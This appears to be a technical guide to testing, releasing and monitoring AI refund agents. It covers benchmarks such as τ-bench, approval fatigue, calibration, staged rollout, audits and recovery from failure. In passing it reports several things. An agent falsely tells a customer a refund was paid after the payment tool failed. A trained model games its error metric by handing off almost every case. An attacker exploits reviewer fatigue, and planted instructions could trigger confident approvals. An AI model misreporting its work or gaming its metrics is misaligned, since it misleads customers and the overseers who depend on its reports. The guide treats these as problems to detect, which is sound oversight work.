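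Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the fatigue curve he assumed. His study had no human participants. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports the curve's direction but not its exact shape. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by sending many harmless requests before the harmful one. In Turan's simulation, 50 such requests gave the attacker a 40% chance of success against a system that escalated most routine actions, and no chance against one that escalated about a quarter of them.

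### Routing by the model's confidence

Even when the average error rate is 1%, some cases are much more likely to be wrong than others. A retailer could ask the model for the probability, q, that its answer is right, and estimate the probability of error as 1 − q. With a $500 loss, a $2 review and a reviewer who catches 89% of errors, the rule would escalate any refund for which q is below about 99.55%.

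This works only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that it is right about 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence. Suppose it reports 99.8% confidence on claims about damage in transit but gets 3% of them wrong because it misreads the policy. The rule calculates the value of a review as 89 cents and skips it, although the true value is $13.35. If the model reports too little confidence, the rule sends staff too many easy cases.

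In a separate technical test, Yan found that routing uncertain cases to a person can achieve little when a model is confident in its errors. The model labelled software tools by their consequences, such as deleting data or spending money, so that a "never" rule could block them. The rule failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending low-confidence labels to a person reduced this to 11%, while the share of harmless tools that caused an unnecessary block or prompt rose from 4% to 7%. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

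The retailer should therefore check the model's calibration on the retailer's own past cases before using confidence to route refunds, and again after a model update. The fixed rule that sends refunds above $200 to staff should still apply, because a planted instruction may cause the model to approve a refund with full confidence.

### Fewer reviews or more?

People often know things neither the agent nor a classifier can see. A clerk may remember that a supplier shipped a faulty batch of lamps last week, and a developer knows which "test" database customers actually use. A person can also take responsibility for a decision and explain it to the customer. These are good reasons to keep people involved, and Yan's results suggest people can review requests reasonably well when the requests are few and clear.

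Frequent approval can make a company feel safer than it is, because its records may show that an employee approved every action even if that employee would have caught only one dangerous request in twenty. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewers also get worse over time, because people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to supervise it. They recommend interfaces that slow people down at important moments, rotation between tasks and regular practice of the underlying work, rather than removing the reviewers.

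Anthropic opposes laws requiring approval of every action, arguing that they would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic benefits commercially when users approve fewer actions, but companies with different products have raised similar concerns. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Perplexity also identifies approval fatigue as a core weakness and that Microsoft recommends escalating only high-impact or uncertain actions.

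The evidence favours that approach over approval of every step. A clerk who sees ten large refunds a day, each with the order record, the photo and the exact payment, is much more likely to find an error than one who clicks through 300 small ones. These studies did not measure reviewers who see only a few high-stakes requests about systems they are responsible for, so the size of the improvement is still unknown.

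### Maturity

Human approval is on by default in some widely used products, including Codex, although Claude Code has moved away from that default. Other commercial products offer it as an option. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can ask a person to confirm an action or let them change its details before it runs. Coding products also let users approve plans and interrupt the agent. Reviewing finished work needs no special software, and people were the final check on many of the production agents that Pan and colleagues studied.

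Microsoft sells approval tools that can escalate selected cases, but each company has to set and test its own thresholds. Calibrated alarms such as CURA's, and escalation that adjusts to a reviewer's fatigue, are research prototypes.

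## Testing an agent before release

Whether human review is worth its cost depends on how often the agent is wrong. A company can estimate the agent's error rate before release by testing it on cases with known answers. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of the cases and the grading, and public tests have had serious faults in both.

### Building a test

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built the customer-service test behind several of the experiments described earlier. They worked at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. Each task has five parts, which a retailer could copy:

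| Part | In τ-bench's shop | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 500 invented customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders | A copy of the order system with invented customers |
| Tools | 7 that change data, 8 that do not | Look up an order, read the policy, issue a refund, send a message |
| Written policy | Rules such as one return or exchange per delivered order | The refund policy |
| Simulated user | A language model with a hidden instruction | A customer who ordered six lamps and received one broken |
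| Expected result | The correct changes to the database, and any facts the user must hear | One $60 refund to the original card |

In one τ-bench task, a model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy does not allow both, so her instruction is to choose whichever saves more money and to ask for both amounts. The instruction also describes her as sad, in debt and very brief. The agent can't see the instruction, so it has to ask her what she wants.

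When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the only correct outcome, a return of the bottle with the money going to a particular credit card. It also searches the agent's messages for the two amounts, "54.04" and "41.64". The score is:

score = (database correct) × (required facts stated)

Each factor is 1 or 0, so the agent passes only if it gets both right. This check is quick and works whatever course the conversation takes, but it ignores how the agent reached the result. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by returning the bottle without asking Davis to confirm, and still pass. The retailer can catch such cases by checking the log of each test against its history rules, such as "verify identity before refunding".

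A simulated customer can repeat the same request hundreds of times in slightly different words, but may not behave like a real one. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people in these tests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had people play the user in 165 τ-bench tasks to measure how their behaviour differs from that of simulated users. The retailer could have its staff play some of the customers, including a few who lie.

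### Harder versions of τ-bench

Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025, with tasks in which the agent must guide a user who also takes some of the steps. The next version followed in March 2026. According to Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026), it has 375 tasks in four domains: airline, retail, telecoms and banking.

In the banking tasks of Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the agent has to find the relevant rules in 698 internal documents. Sierra reports that GPT-5.2, the best model when the benchmark was released, completed about 25% of the tasks. It still completed only 40% when the researchers gave it exactly the documents it needed, so finding the right policy was only part of the difficulty. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2.

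The new version also tests agents on simulated phone calls with accents, street noise and interruptions. Voice agents completed 26% to 38% of tasks under these conditions, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before answering. The voice agents often misheard a name or email address and then could not verify the caller. A retailer that plans to use an agent to answer the phone therefore can't rely on results from text chats.

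### Wrong answer keys

A test can also mark a correct agent wrong. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), working at Amazon, audited the original τ-bench and found errors that limited scores to roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. The answer key for one retail task had the agent exchange an item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different version. The key for an airline task had the agent give a passenger a $150 certificate for a delay without first making the change or cancellation that the policy requires.

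The simulated users' instructions also lacked necessary detail in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For example, a user might ask to pay with "the credit card" when they had two on file and the test accepted only one. Yao and colleagues had tried to prevent this by running each retail task more than 40 times and inspecting those that agents rarely solved.

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and retested the same models. GPT-5's score on the airline tasks rose from 45.3% to 78.9%. A company that had rejected the model because of the first score would have been misled mostly by faults in the test. Princeton's results page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, now carries a warning that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults. Sierra included many corrections in its March 2026 release.

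Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts check 112 results from τ²-bench's retail tasks. The experts disagreed with 11 of them: the test had failed eight successful runs and passed three unsuccessful ones. One agent correctly told a customer that their remaining flights cost $708, but the answer key expected $1,628 because it included flights the customer was cancelling. (The paper lists this among its retail results, although the task is about flights.)

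The three false passes are more worrying for a company. In one, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred them to a person without attempting either return. The agent passed because the reference solution also left the database unchanged. *Veritas* (2026) found 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose reference solution makes no change to the database. Such tasks are useful for testing whether an agent refuses a forbidden request, but they need a second check, such as whether the agent explained the refusal.

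Checking a test takes a manageable amount of time. In a study by Vaghasiya and colleagues, experts spent 89 hours checking 496 tasks from four benchmarks, or about 11 minutes per task. The retailer could start with the cases its agent fails, but it should also read a sample of passes, because false passes make the agent look safer than it is.

### Why average success misleads

Suppose two refund agents each succeed in 90% of test runs. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every case. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of the cases and always fails on the other 10%, which all involve gifts.

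Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k* to distinguish such agents. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If there are T tasks and pₜ is the agent's success rate on task t, then:

pass^k = (1/T) × Σ pₜ^k

Over eight attempts, agent A scores 0.9^8, or 43%. Agent B scores 0.9 × 1^8 + 0.1 × 0^8, or 90%.

The similarly named *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits tasks where a program can identify a successful attempt, such as writing code that has reliable tests. Agent A's pass@8 is almost 100%, but the agent can still give a customer the wrong refund.

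Nobody knows an agent's true success rate on a task, so testers estimate pass^k from repeated runs. If the agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With nine successes in ten runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and nine of them leave out the failure, so the estimate is 20%. The estimate is rough for a single task, but the errors tend to cancel over many tasks.

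In the original 2024 tests, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs on the retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been only about 2% (0.61^8). GPT-4o was therefore much more reliable on some tasks than on others, and it is worth finding out which ones.

Agents A and B would each get about 1,000 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly requests wrong, a total that pass^k does not measure. Agent B is still the better choice, because the retailer can discover in testing that it fails on gifts and send those requests to staff. Agent A's failures follow no pattern, so the retailer would have to check every request. For either agent, a run should count as a success only if the agent also followed the rules, as in the safe success rate used to measure the verifier tax.

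### How many clean runs are enough

An agent that passes every test may still have a substantial error rate. Let p be the true probability of failure. If the runs are independent, the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

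p ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong refunds a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A retailer that wants evidence of fewer than one wrong refund in 1,000 needs 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, it needs about 4,750 runs in total, with no further failures. A perfect score on all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2.6%.

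The bound applies only to requests like those in the test, and the runs must be independent. Running 30 cases 100 times each gives 3,000 runs but covers only 30 situations. If none of them involves a gift, the test provides no evidence about gifts. The retailer needs a few thousand different cases, ideally drawn from real requests in their usual proportions.

Tests can't establish that very rare disasters won't happen. Showing that an agent deletes the production database less than once in a million tasks would take three million runs without a deletion. It is much easier to give the agent an account that cannot delete the database.

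### Reliability over 24 months of model releases

The study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton is the broadest attempt to measure reliability separately from average success. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require browsing the web and using files, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known faults. Each agent attempted each task five times.

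The researchers divided reliability into four dimensions, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated each task under the same conditions | Low to modest in all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones |
| Robustness | Reworded requests, made tools fail and changed data formats | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but rewording still hurt many of them |
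| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was | Confidence became more realistic in recent models |
| Safety | Had a model search the logs for broken rules and rate their severity | Recent leading models broke far fewer rules |

The formula for *outcome consistency*, the part of consistency that concerns success and failure, is:

consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

Here p̂ₜ is the share of the five runs in which the agent succeeded at task t. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect consistency score, so the score has to be read alongside accuracy. If the formula used the agents' true success rates instead of p̂ₜ, agent A would score 0.64 and agent B would score 1.

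Five runs is a small sample for this formula. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2, because it sometimes succeeds or fails four or five times by luck. The published scores therefore probably make inconsistent agents look somewhat better than they are.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structured tools make consistent behaviour easier than the open web does. If they are right, a company can make its agent more reliable by giving it a narrower task, as most production teams already do.

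The safety results are more encouraging, since the newest leading models broke fewer rules on τ-bench and serious violations were rare. The most common violation in all models was an incorrect charge or refund. A refund function that takes the price from the order record, like the wrapper described earlier, would prevent many of these errors in any model.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and the benchmark closest to business use has only 26 tasks. GPT-4o searched for violations and may have missed some. The researchers switched off random sampling in the models that allow it, so agents with ordinary settings may be less consistent. The results may not apply to the newer models the companies have released since May 2026.

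### Will better models make reliability tests unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is worth measuring separately from success rate even as models improve, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones. They accept that separate measurement would be pointless for a perfect model, since a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence.

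The strength of the objection depends on the agent's average success rate. Under the consistency formula, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can have an outcome consistency anywhere from 0.64 to 1, so the average is a poor guide to how predictable the agent is. At 99%, consistency must be at least 0.96. A separate consistency score therefore adds very little for a simple task that an agent almost always gets right.

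A high score on one set of requests doesn't guarantee the same score when customers phrase them differently. A 99% success rate would still leave the retailer with 100 wrong refunds a month, and it would need to know whether they had anything in common. Better models will probably make agents more reliable, but companies are also likely to give them harder work, and each company will still have to test its own agent on its own requests.

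### Calibration

Sending only the doubtful refunds to a clerk works if the agent's confidence is realistic. To measure *calibration*, testers group cases by the confidence the agent reported and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (share of cases in the group) × |success rate − average confidence|

Suppose the agent reports 95% confidence on 80 of 100 refunds and gets 76 right, or 95%. It reports 60% confidence on the other 20 but gets only 8 right, or 40%. Its calibration is 1 − (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2), or 0.96.

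Choosing which cases to review requires high *discrimination*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Good calibration isn't enough. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every refund and gets 90% right is perfectly calibrated, but the retailer can't tell which refunds are doubtful. Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination generally improved in recent models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models.

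Faulty answer keys distort these scores too. If an agent is confident and correct but the key is wrong, the agent appears overconfident. Calibration improved markedly when Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks.

### How companies make their own tests

Public benchmarks can help a company choose a model, but they don't cover its products or refund policy. Five of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had built their own benchmarks. One started from scratch with expert-labelled cases. The other four adapted material they already had, such as old test cases, system logs and support tickets. Teams in several fields began with a small set of questions and approved answers, then added cases from real use after an expert had checked them.

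The retailer could begin with several hundred closed refund requests. Experienced clerks would use the policy and the evidence to decide the right outcome for each, without seeing the original decisions, because some of those were wrong. The agent would then handle the same requests on a copy of the database.

Replaying a log works well as long as the agent needs only what is in it. If the agent asks for a second photo and the original clerk didn't, the log contains no answer. The retailer can then have a simulated customer continue the conversation based on the facts of the real case.

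Experts are also good at writing cases that look easy to a programmer. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested models on 150 tasks that people with customer-support experience wrote for an invented computer-parts shop. The best model failed about 40% of them in December 2025. In one task, several models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database listed as "VortexLabs". They found nothing and told the customer the shop didn't sell those graphics cards. A test database with tidy records would not have revealed this fault.

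### Why most interviewed teams had no benchmark

The other 15 teams (75%) had no benchmark, and Pan and colleagues' interviews suggest that the main reason was the effort of building one. Regulated fields such as insurance and healthcare have little public data, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling cases. When a company adapts its agent to each client, the tools and conversations differ so much that one client's test is of little use for the next.

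Only 39% of the surveyed teams compared their agents with existing software or human work, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. For example, one human-resources agent replaced a mix of software and human work, which made a direct technical comparison difficult.

Coding teams have an easier task because they can run their tests after every change and quickly get a clear answer. When an insurer's AI agent judges whether a treatment is medically necessary, only an expert can say whether the agent is right, and two experts may disagree. A wrongly approved claim may never be noticed.

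Even code tests need checking. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that 28 tasks, about a third of the total, needed repair in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The most common fault was a test that checked for something the instructions had not mentioned. One task was to speed up a database query, but its test also required every byte of the database file to stay the same.

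The refund desk falls between the two, because code can verify the amount, the card and the order, but someone has to judge whether a photo shows a broken lamp. The retailer can therefore automate most of its test and have its experts review only the photos and the unusual claims.

### Using a model as the grader

A *model grader* is a language model that reads the agent's work and decides whether it meets written criteria. It can judge things that a database comparison can't, such as whether a refusal was polite and clear, but it makes mistakes.

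Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench, a benchmark graded by a model, 23 times with the same agent and the same 95 tasks. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, partly because the agent did not always work in the same way and partly because the grader wrote new criteria for each task on every run. A company should have people write the criteria once and keep them fixed.

Agreement rates can make a grader look better than it is. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026), a model grader and a program agreed on 74% of 99 retail conversations. However, most runs in this test passed, and two graders that pass most runs will often agree by chance. The paper reports a *kappa* of 0.09, a measure on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

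kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement works out to about 71%, so the two graders agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. The program may have been wrong in some of these cases, but the grader couldn't replace the program.

A reliable agent needs a grader that is even more accurate. Suppose an agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, and a grader catches all of those but also rejects 5% of the correct ones. In 100 cases, the grader will report about six failures, and about five of them will be refunds the agent handled correctly.

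To catch such mistakes, two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had the grader give each answer a confidence score. Experts reviewed the low-scoring answers, along with a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without the random sample, the experts would miss mistakes the grader made with high confidence.

Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend using code to check every fact it can, using a model only for the rest, and never letting the model overrule a failed check. Their own benchmark follows this design, and its results matched expert judgments in 401 of 420 cases. In the other 19, the benchmark failed runs that were successful. The comparison with other benchmarks is loose because the tasks and models differ, and the researchers were testing their own product. The design is still sensible for a refund desk, where a polite message should never make up for a refund to the wrong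 card.

### Retesting after every change

A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions and tools. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use and evidence from the exact system in question. If the company changes the model, a prompt, a policy or a tool, it has to retest whatever the change could affect.

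Even upgrading to a better model can break an agent. Pan and colleagues found that teams had fitted their prompts and tests to the behavior of one model, and that new models sometimes disrupted the workflow. One team kept older models running alongside the new ones for this reason.

A *regression test* is a case that the company reruns after each change to check that what used to work still works. Every mistake found in production can become a new regression test. If the agent once refunded six lamps when only one was broken, the company should keep that request as a permanent test.

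A small change in the total score after an update, such as a fall from about 90% to 85% on 100 cases, could easily be chance. Running each case several times and comparing the old and new versions case by case is more informative. If the old version solved a gift refund in ten out of ten runs and the new one solves it in four, something has probably gone wrong, even if the total score is unchanged.

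The company can also check whether its test catches faults by breaking the agent on purpose. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* reversed the agent's escalation rule on τ²-bench and, separately, removed its tool for exchanging items. None of the automatically generated retail scenarios named the missing tool in its grading criteria. The retailer could reverse its own rule about when to call a clerk, and if no case fails, its test doesn't cover escalation.

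A team should withhold some test cases from the developers who adjust the prompts, because they may otherwise tune the agent to those cases. Releasing the agent gradually to live traffic can then reveal problems that the test cases did not cover.

### Maturity

Some commercial products include optional testing tools. Amazon's AgentCore, for example, offers quality evaluations alongside its policy engine. Companies can also run τ³-bench themselves. None of these supplies realistic test cases with correct answers for a company's own policies, and producing those cases takes the most work.

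Repeated runs and regression tests are established software practice. Scores that combine consistency, robustness and predictability are still research prototypes, and so are automatically generated test suites.

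## Gradual release, monitoring and recovery

Some faults appear only once a tested agent serves real customers, so a careful company hands over real work in stages, monitors what the agent does and keeps a way to take the work back.

### From recorded decisions to real refunds

The safest first stage is *shadow mode*, in which software copies each production request to the new agent while the existing process keeps serving the customer. At the refund desk, clerks decide and pay as before. The agent reads the same message and looks up the real order, but the harness only records the refund the agent requests, without paying it. *Releasing AI Features Without Breaking Production* (tianpan.co, 2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends starting here because users face no risk.

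The retailer could then widen the agent's authority as follows. The thresholds are examples, and each company has to set its own.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Measurement that permits the next stage | Measurement that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Propose refunds that nobody pays | In 1,000 cases, experts find no more mistakes than the clerks made | Any proposed refund to the wrong person |
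| Internal users | Refund employees' own purchases | For a month, every payment matches exactly one case | Any payment without a matching case |
| 5% of customers | Refund up to $100 | Audited mistakes and transfers to clerks stay at or below their agreed limits for two months | Three mistakes in one day's audit, or a broken hard rule |
| All customers | Refund up to $200 | None, since larger refunds stay with staff | 16 mistakes in a month's 1,000 audits |

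When the agent and the clerk disagree in shadow mode, the agent isn't necessarily wrong, so an expert should judge both decisions without knowing who made which. Shadow mode also can't show how customers respond to the agent, because its messages, such as a request for a second photo, never reach them. Employees who test the agent do respond to it and readily report problems, but few of them will try to cheat their employer.

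The third stage is a *canary release*, which gives the new version a small share of live traffic while the stable version serves the rest (MLflow, *Canary Deployment for AI Models*). *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the digital bank Nubank releases only versions that pass offline evaluation, then measures them in A/B tests, which give different versions to different customers at the same time. If the retailer's canary served 1% of customers, it would handle about 100 requests a month. Even a month with no failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, so a canary this small is good for catching gross faults but nearly useless for confirming a low error rate.

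*Shadow to Autopilot* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends that, before letting the agent act alone, the company prove it can roll back a canary release in under 60 seconds. Rolling back prevents further mistakes, but the retailer still has to recover any money the agent has already paid out.

### Traces and audits

A *trace* is a record of each model call, tool call and result. Part of the trace for a broken lamp might look like this:

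| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Tool call | Look up order 48231 |
| Result | Six lamps at $60 each |
| Tool call | Refund $60 to the original card |
| Result | Error: payment service unavailable |
| Message to customer | "We have refunded your lamp." |

Someone who read only the message would pass this case. *trajectory-judge* (2026) gives model graders eight rules for reading a refund agent's trace step by step. One requires the agent to refund exactly the amount the eligibility check authorised. Another allows the agent to tell the customer only what the tool results support, and the message above breaks this rule. Code can check the first rule, but the second usually needs a reader.

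Nubank logs the inputs, outputs, delays and errors of every tool call. Traces like these can show where a failure began, but they contain customers' personal data, so the bank masks sensitive fields, restricts access and limits how long it keeps them. In the customer-service system that *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes, traces feed a queue for human review and a set of cases for replay, but they never change the live rules directly.

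If the retailer wants to know its error rate, it needs to audit a random sample of cases. Clerks will find more mistakes per hour by checking suspicious cases, such as those in which a customer complained, but the share of mistakes among complaints is a poor guide to the share among other cases.

### How long a doubled error rate takes to detect

Suppose a model update raises the agent's error rate from 1% to 2%. Clerks audit a random 10% of the 10,000 monthly requests, so they expect about 10 mistakes in a normal month and about 20 after the update. Both numbers vary by chance, so an alarm that goes off at 16 mistakes will be triggered in about 5% of months if the agent is unchanged and about 84% if its error rate has doubled.

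The retailer therefore needs about 1,000 audits to notice the change with reasonable confidence:

days to detect ≈ 1,000 / (requests per day × share audited)

With 333 requests a day and the $2 cost per review used earlier, the choice looks like this:

| Share audited | Time to detect | Extra wrong refunds by then | Audit cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 months | 1,000 | $200 |
| 10% | 1 month | 100 | $2,000 |
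| 100% | 3 days | 10 | $20,000 |

At $60 each, the extra mistakes cost $6,000 a month, which is less than auditing every refund would cost. The table also applies only if clerks recognise every mistake. If they recognise half, detection takes twice as long.

Large changes show up much sooner. If the error rate jumped to 20%, the 33 audits on the first day would contain about seven mistakes. With an unchanged agent, a day's audits would contain three or more mistakes only about one day in 200.

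Published audits are often too small to detect a doubling in the error rate. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), experts found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 segments of a support agent's conversations (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.6%). That is good evidence that the agent met its 5% limit, but a second audit of the same size could easily miss a rise to 1.4%.

### Alerts and automatic stops

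Software can count every refund, so an alert on the refund rate doesn't need a clerk. If the agent normally pays 333 refunds a day, chance alone moves the total by about 18 (the square root of 333), and an alarm at 390 would rarely go off without cause. Like the daily spending cap, it would catch an agent that paid every claim twice. But doubling the error rate from 1% to 2% adds at most about three wrong refunds a day, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation. The retailer therefore needs rate alerts for runaway behaviour and audits for subtler problems. It should also set an alarm for unusually few refunds, which could mean that the payment tool has stopped working.

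An automatic stop, or *circuit breaker*, is ordinary software that disables a tool when a measurement passes a limit. It suits events that are almost never legitimate, such as two payments for the same lamp. The monthly audit alarm should alert a person instead, because it will go off falsely about once in 20 normal months. The breaker should also disable as little as possible. If it switches off only the refund tool, the agent can still answer questions and pass claims to staff. At four minutes each, 333 claims a day would take staff about 22 hours, so the retailer needs at least three clerks on call.

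### Six versions of a food-delivery agent

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed operating figures for an agent much like the one at the refund desk. Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan, uses the agent for refunds, missing items and late orders in seven regions. Keeta wanted to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of its own, and ran six versions of that model between 30 July and 15 October 2026. In each period, both models served a share of customers at the same time, so changes in traffic or software affected both.

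Inspection runs continuously. A model ranks finished conversations by how suspicious they look, and a limited number are analyzed more closely: the most suspicious, some borderline ones, and some with low scores or unusual features, to reveal new kinds of mistake. A separate reviewer must confirm each failure, and none of the inspecting models is told which version produced the conversation. Keeta then determines whether the agent's model, a policy, a tool or the infrastructure was at fault, and retrains the model only on its own mistakes, because it might otherwise learn to work around a broken tool.

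Each version ran through 559 simulated cases before release. The "bad-case rate" is the share of these cases in which inspection confirmed a failure. A version could replace its predecessor only if its combined score for completed cases and bad cases was at least as high as the predecessor's, it had been compared online with GPT-5.4, and a person had approved it.

| Version | Bad-case rate in simulation | Customer satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
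|---|---|---|
| V0 | 6.42% | −4.6 points |
| V1 | 4.35% | −8.0 points |
| V2 | 4.72% | −4.9 points |
| V3 | 4.47% | −3.1 points |
| V4 | 4.11% | +0.3 points |
| V5 | 1.97% | +1.7 points |

GPT-5.4's own bad-case rate was 4.60%. The first update cut the rate by a third, but the gap in satisfaction widened. Few customers leave ratings, so chance may explain some of that, but a company with only the simulated results would have expected an improvement. The last two differences are too small to distinguish from zero, and V5's 1.97% amounts to 11 conversations. The safest reading is that the new model caught up with the old one. Its median reply delay was also 27.7% lower.

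One rejected training method produced a model with a bad-case rate of only 1.88%. But the model did this by transferring customers to a person in the first turn, and it completed just 15.1% of the simulated cases. Gupta and colleagues warn of a milder version of this problem, in which a team can raise satisfaction with its agent by sending the hard cases to people. A company should always judge an agent's error rate together with the share of cases it hands over.

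### Errors that raise no alarm

Most of this monitoring comes from ordinary software operations, where a failing program usually returns an error code, slows down or crashes. But an agent can also have a *silent failure*, which *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) defines as leaving its task incomplete without producing an exception, error code or unusual delay.

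*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that Wu runs himself. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 automatic checks kept passing through most of the failures, and a person reading the output noticed about 70% of them. In one case, a logging bug saved an error page in place of news. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" that had never happened, and the system delivered it as a routine digest.

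These figures describe one unusual system, and Wu selected only incidents that had gone unnoticed for a time, so 70% is not a general rate. The mechanism is likely to occur elsewhere, though, because a language model can turn an error page into a plausible paragraph, while a conventional program tends to stop when it receives one.

Adding a second model to monitor an agent helps less than one might hope, because the monitor can also fail. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up to Wu's study, describes an automated observer that failed silently ten times during development, including two cases in which it confidently reported faults in a working mechanism. Standard metrics also miss failures. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study of seven ways agents fail in production, in which no standard metric detected more than two.

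Reconciliation, an old accounting practice, works better for payments. Every night, the retailer can match its case records and the agent's messages against the payment company's statement. This reveals any refund that was promised but not paid, and any payment without a case, even if every tool reported success. The retailer should also plant a fault occasionally to confirm that the alarm works. Wu began planting faults after finding 67 checks that had been testing nothing for months.

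### A ten-step task that fails at step nine

If each step of a ten-step task succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds only about 90% of the time (0.99^10). Suppose the agent is replacing the broken lamp and also refunding a $10 delivery charge:

| Step | Effect outside the agent | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5. Read the claim, verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, judge the photo | None | None needed |
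| 6. Reserve a new lamp | One lamp fewer for sale | Release the lamp |
| 7. Refund the delivery charge | Payment pending until midnight | Cancel the payment |
| 8. Create a return label | A valid label exists | Void the label |
| 9. Book a courier | The request times out | – |
| 10. Write to the customer | Not yet done | – |

The crudest way to recover from a failure partway through a task is to start the task again. TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, written by a co-founder of the software company Diagrid, objects that this repeats every model call that had already succeeded. At the refund desk, restarting would also reserve a second lamp, and the model might judge the photo differently.

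A *checkpoint* avoids this. After each step, the harness saves the task's progress and the step's result, including the model's assessment of the photo, so the task can resume at step nine. If it resumes hours later, code should first repeat the checks on anything that may have changed, such as whether a clerk has already settled the claim.

A timeout leaves open whether the courier received the booking. A retry is safe only if the action is *idempotent*, meaning that repeating the request has no further effect. The usual method is a key:

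1. Before the first attempt, code creates a key for this action and saves it in the checkpoint.
2. The harness sends the request with the key.
3. The receiving system carries out the request and stores the key with the result.
4. If the reply gets lost, the harness sends the same key again. The receiving system finds the key and returns the stored result without acting twice.

Gupta and colleagues require every tool that takes an action to be safe to repeat, because a model may retry after an unclear result. A tool can recognize a retry if it carries the same key as the first attempt. An engineering blog, appropri8 (2026), suggests the key "refund-X-20260130" for a refund of order X on 30 January. With this format, a retry after midnight would get a new key and the refund would be paid twice, while a valid second claim for another lamp on the same day would be mistaken for a retry and receive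 nothing. A key built from the case number and the step avoids both problems. Code should create the key, since the model might generate a new one for each attempt.

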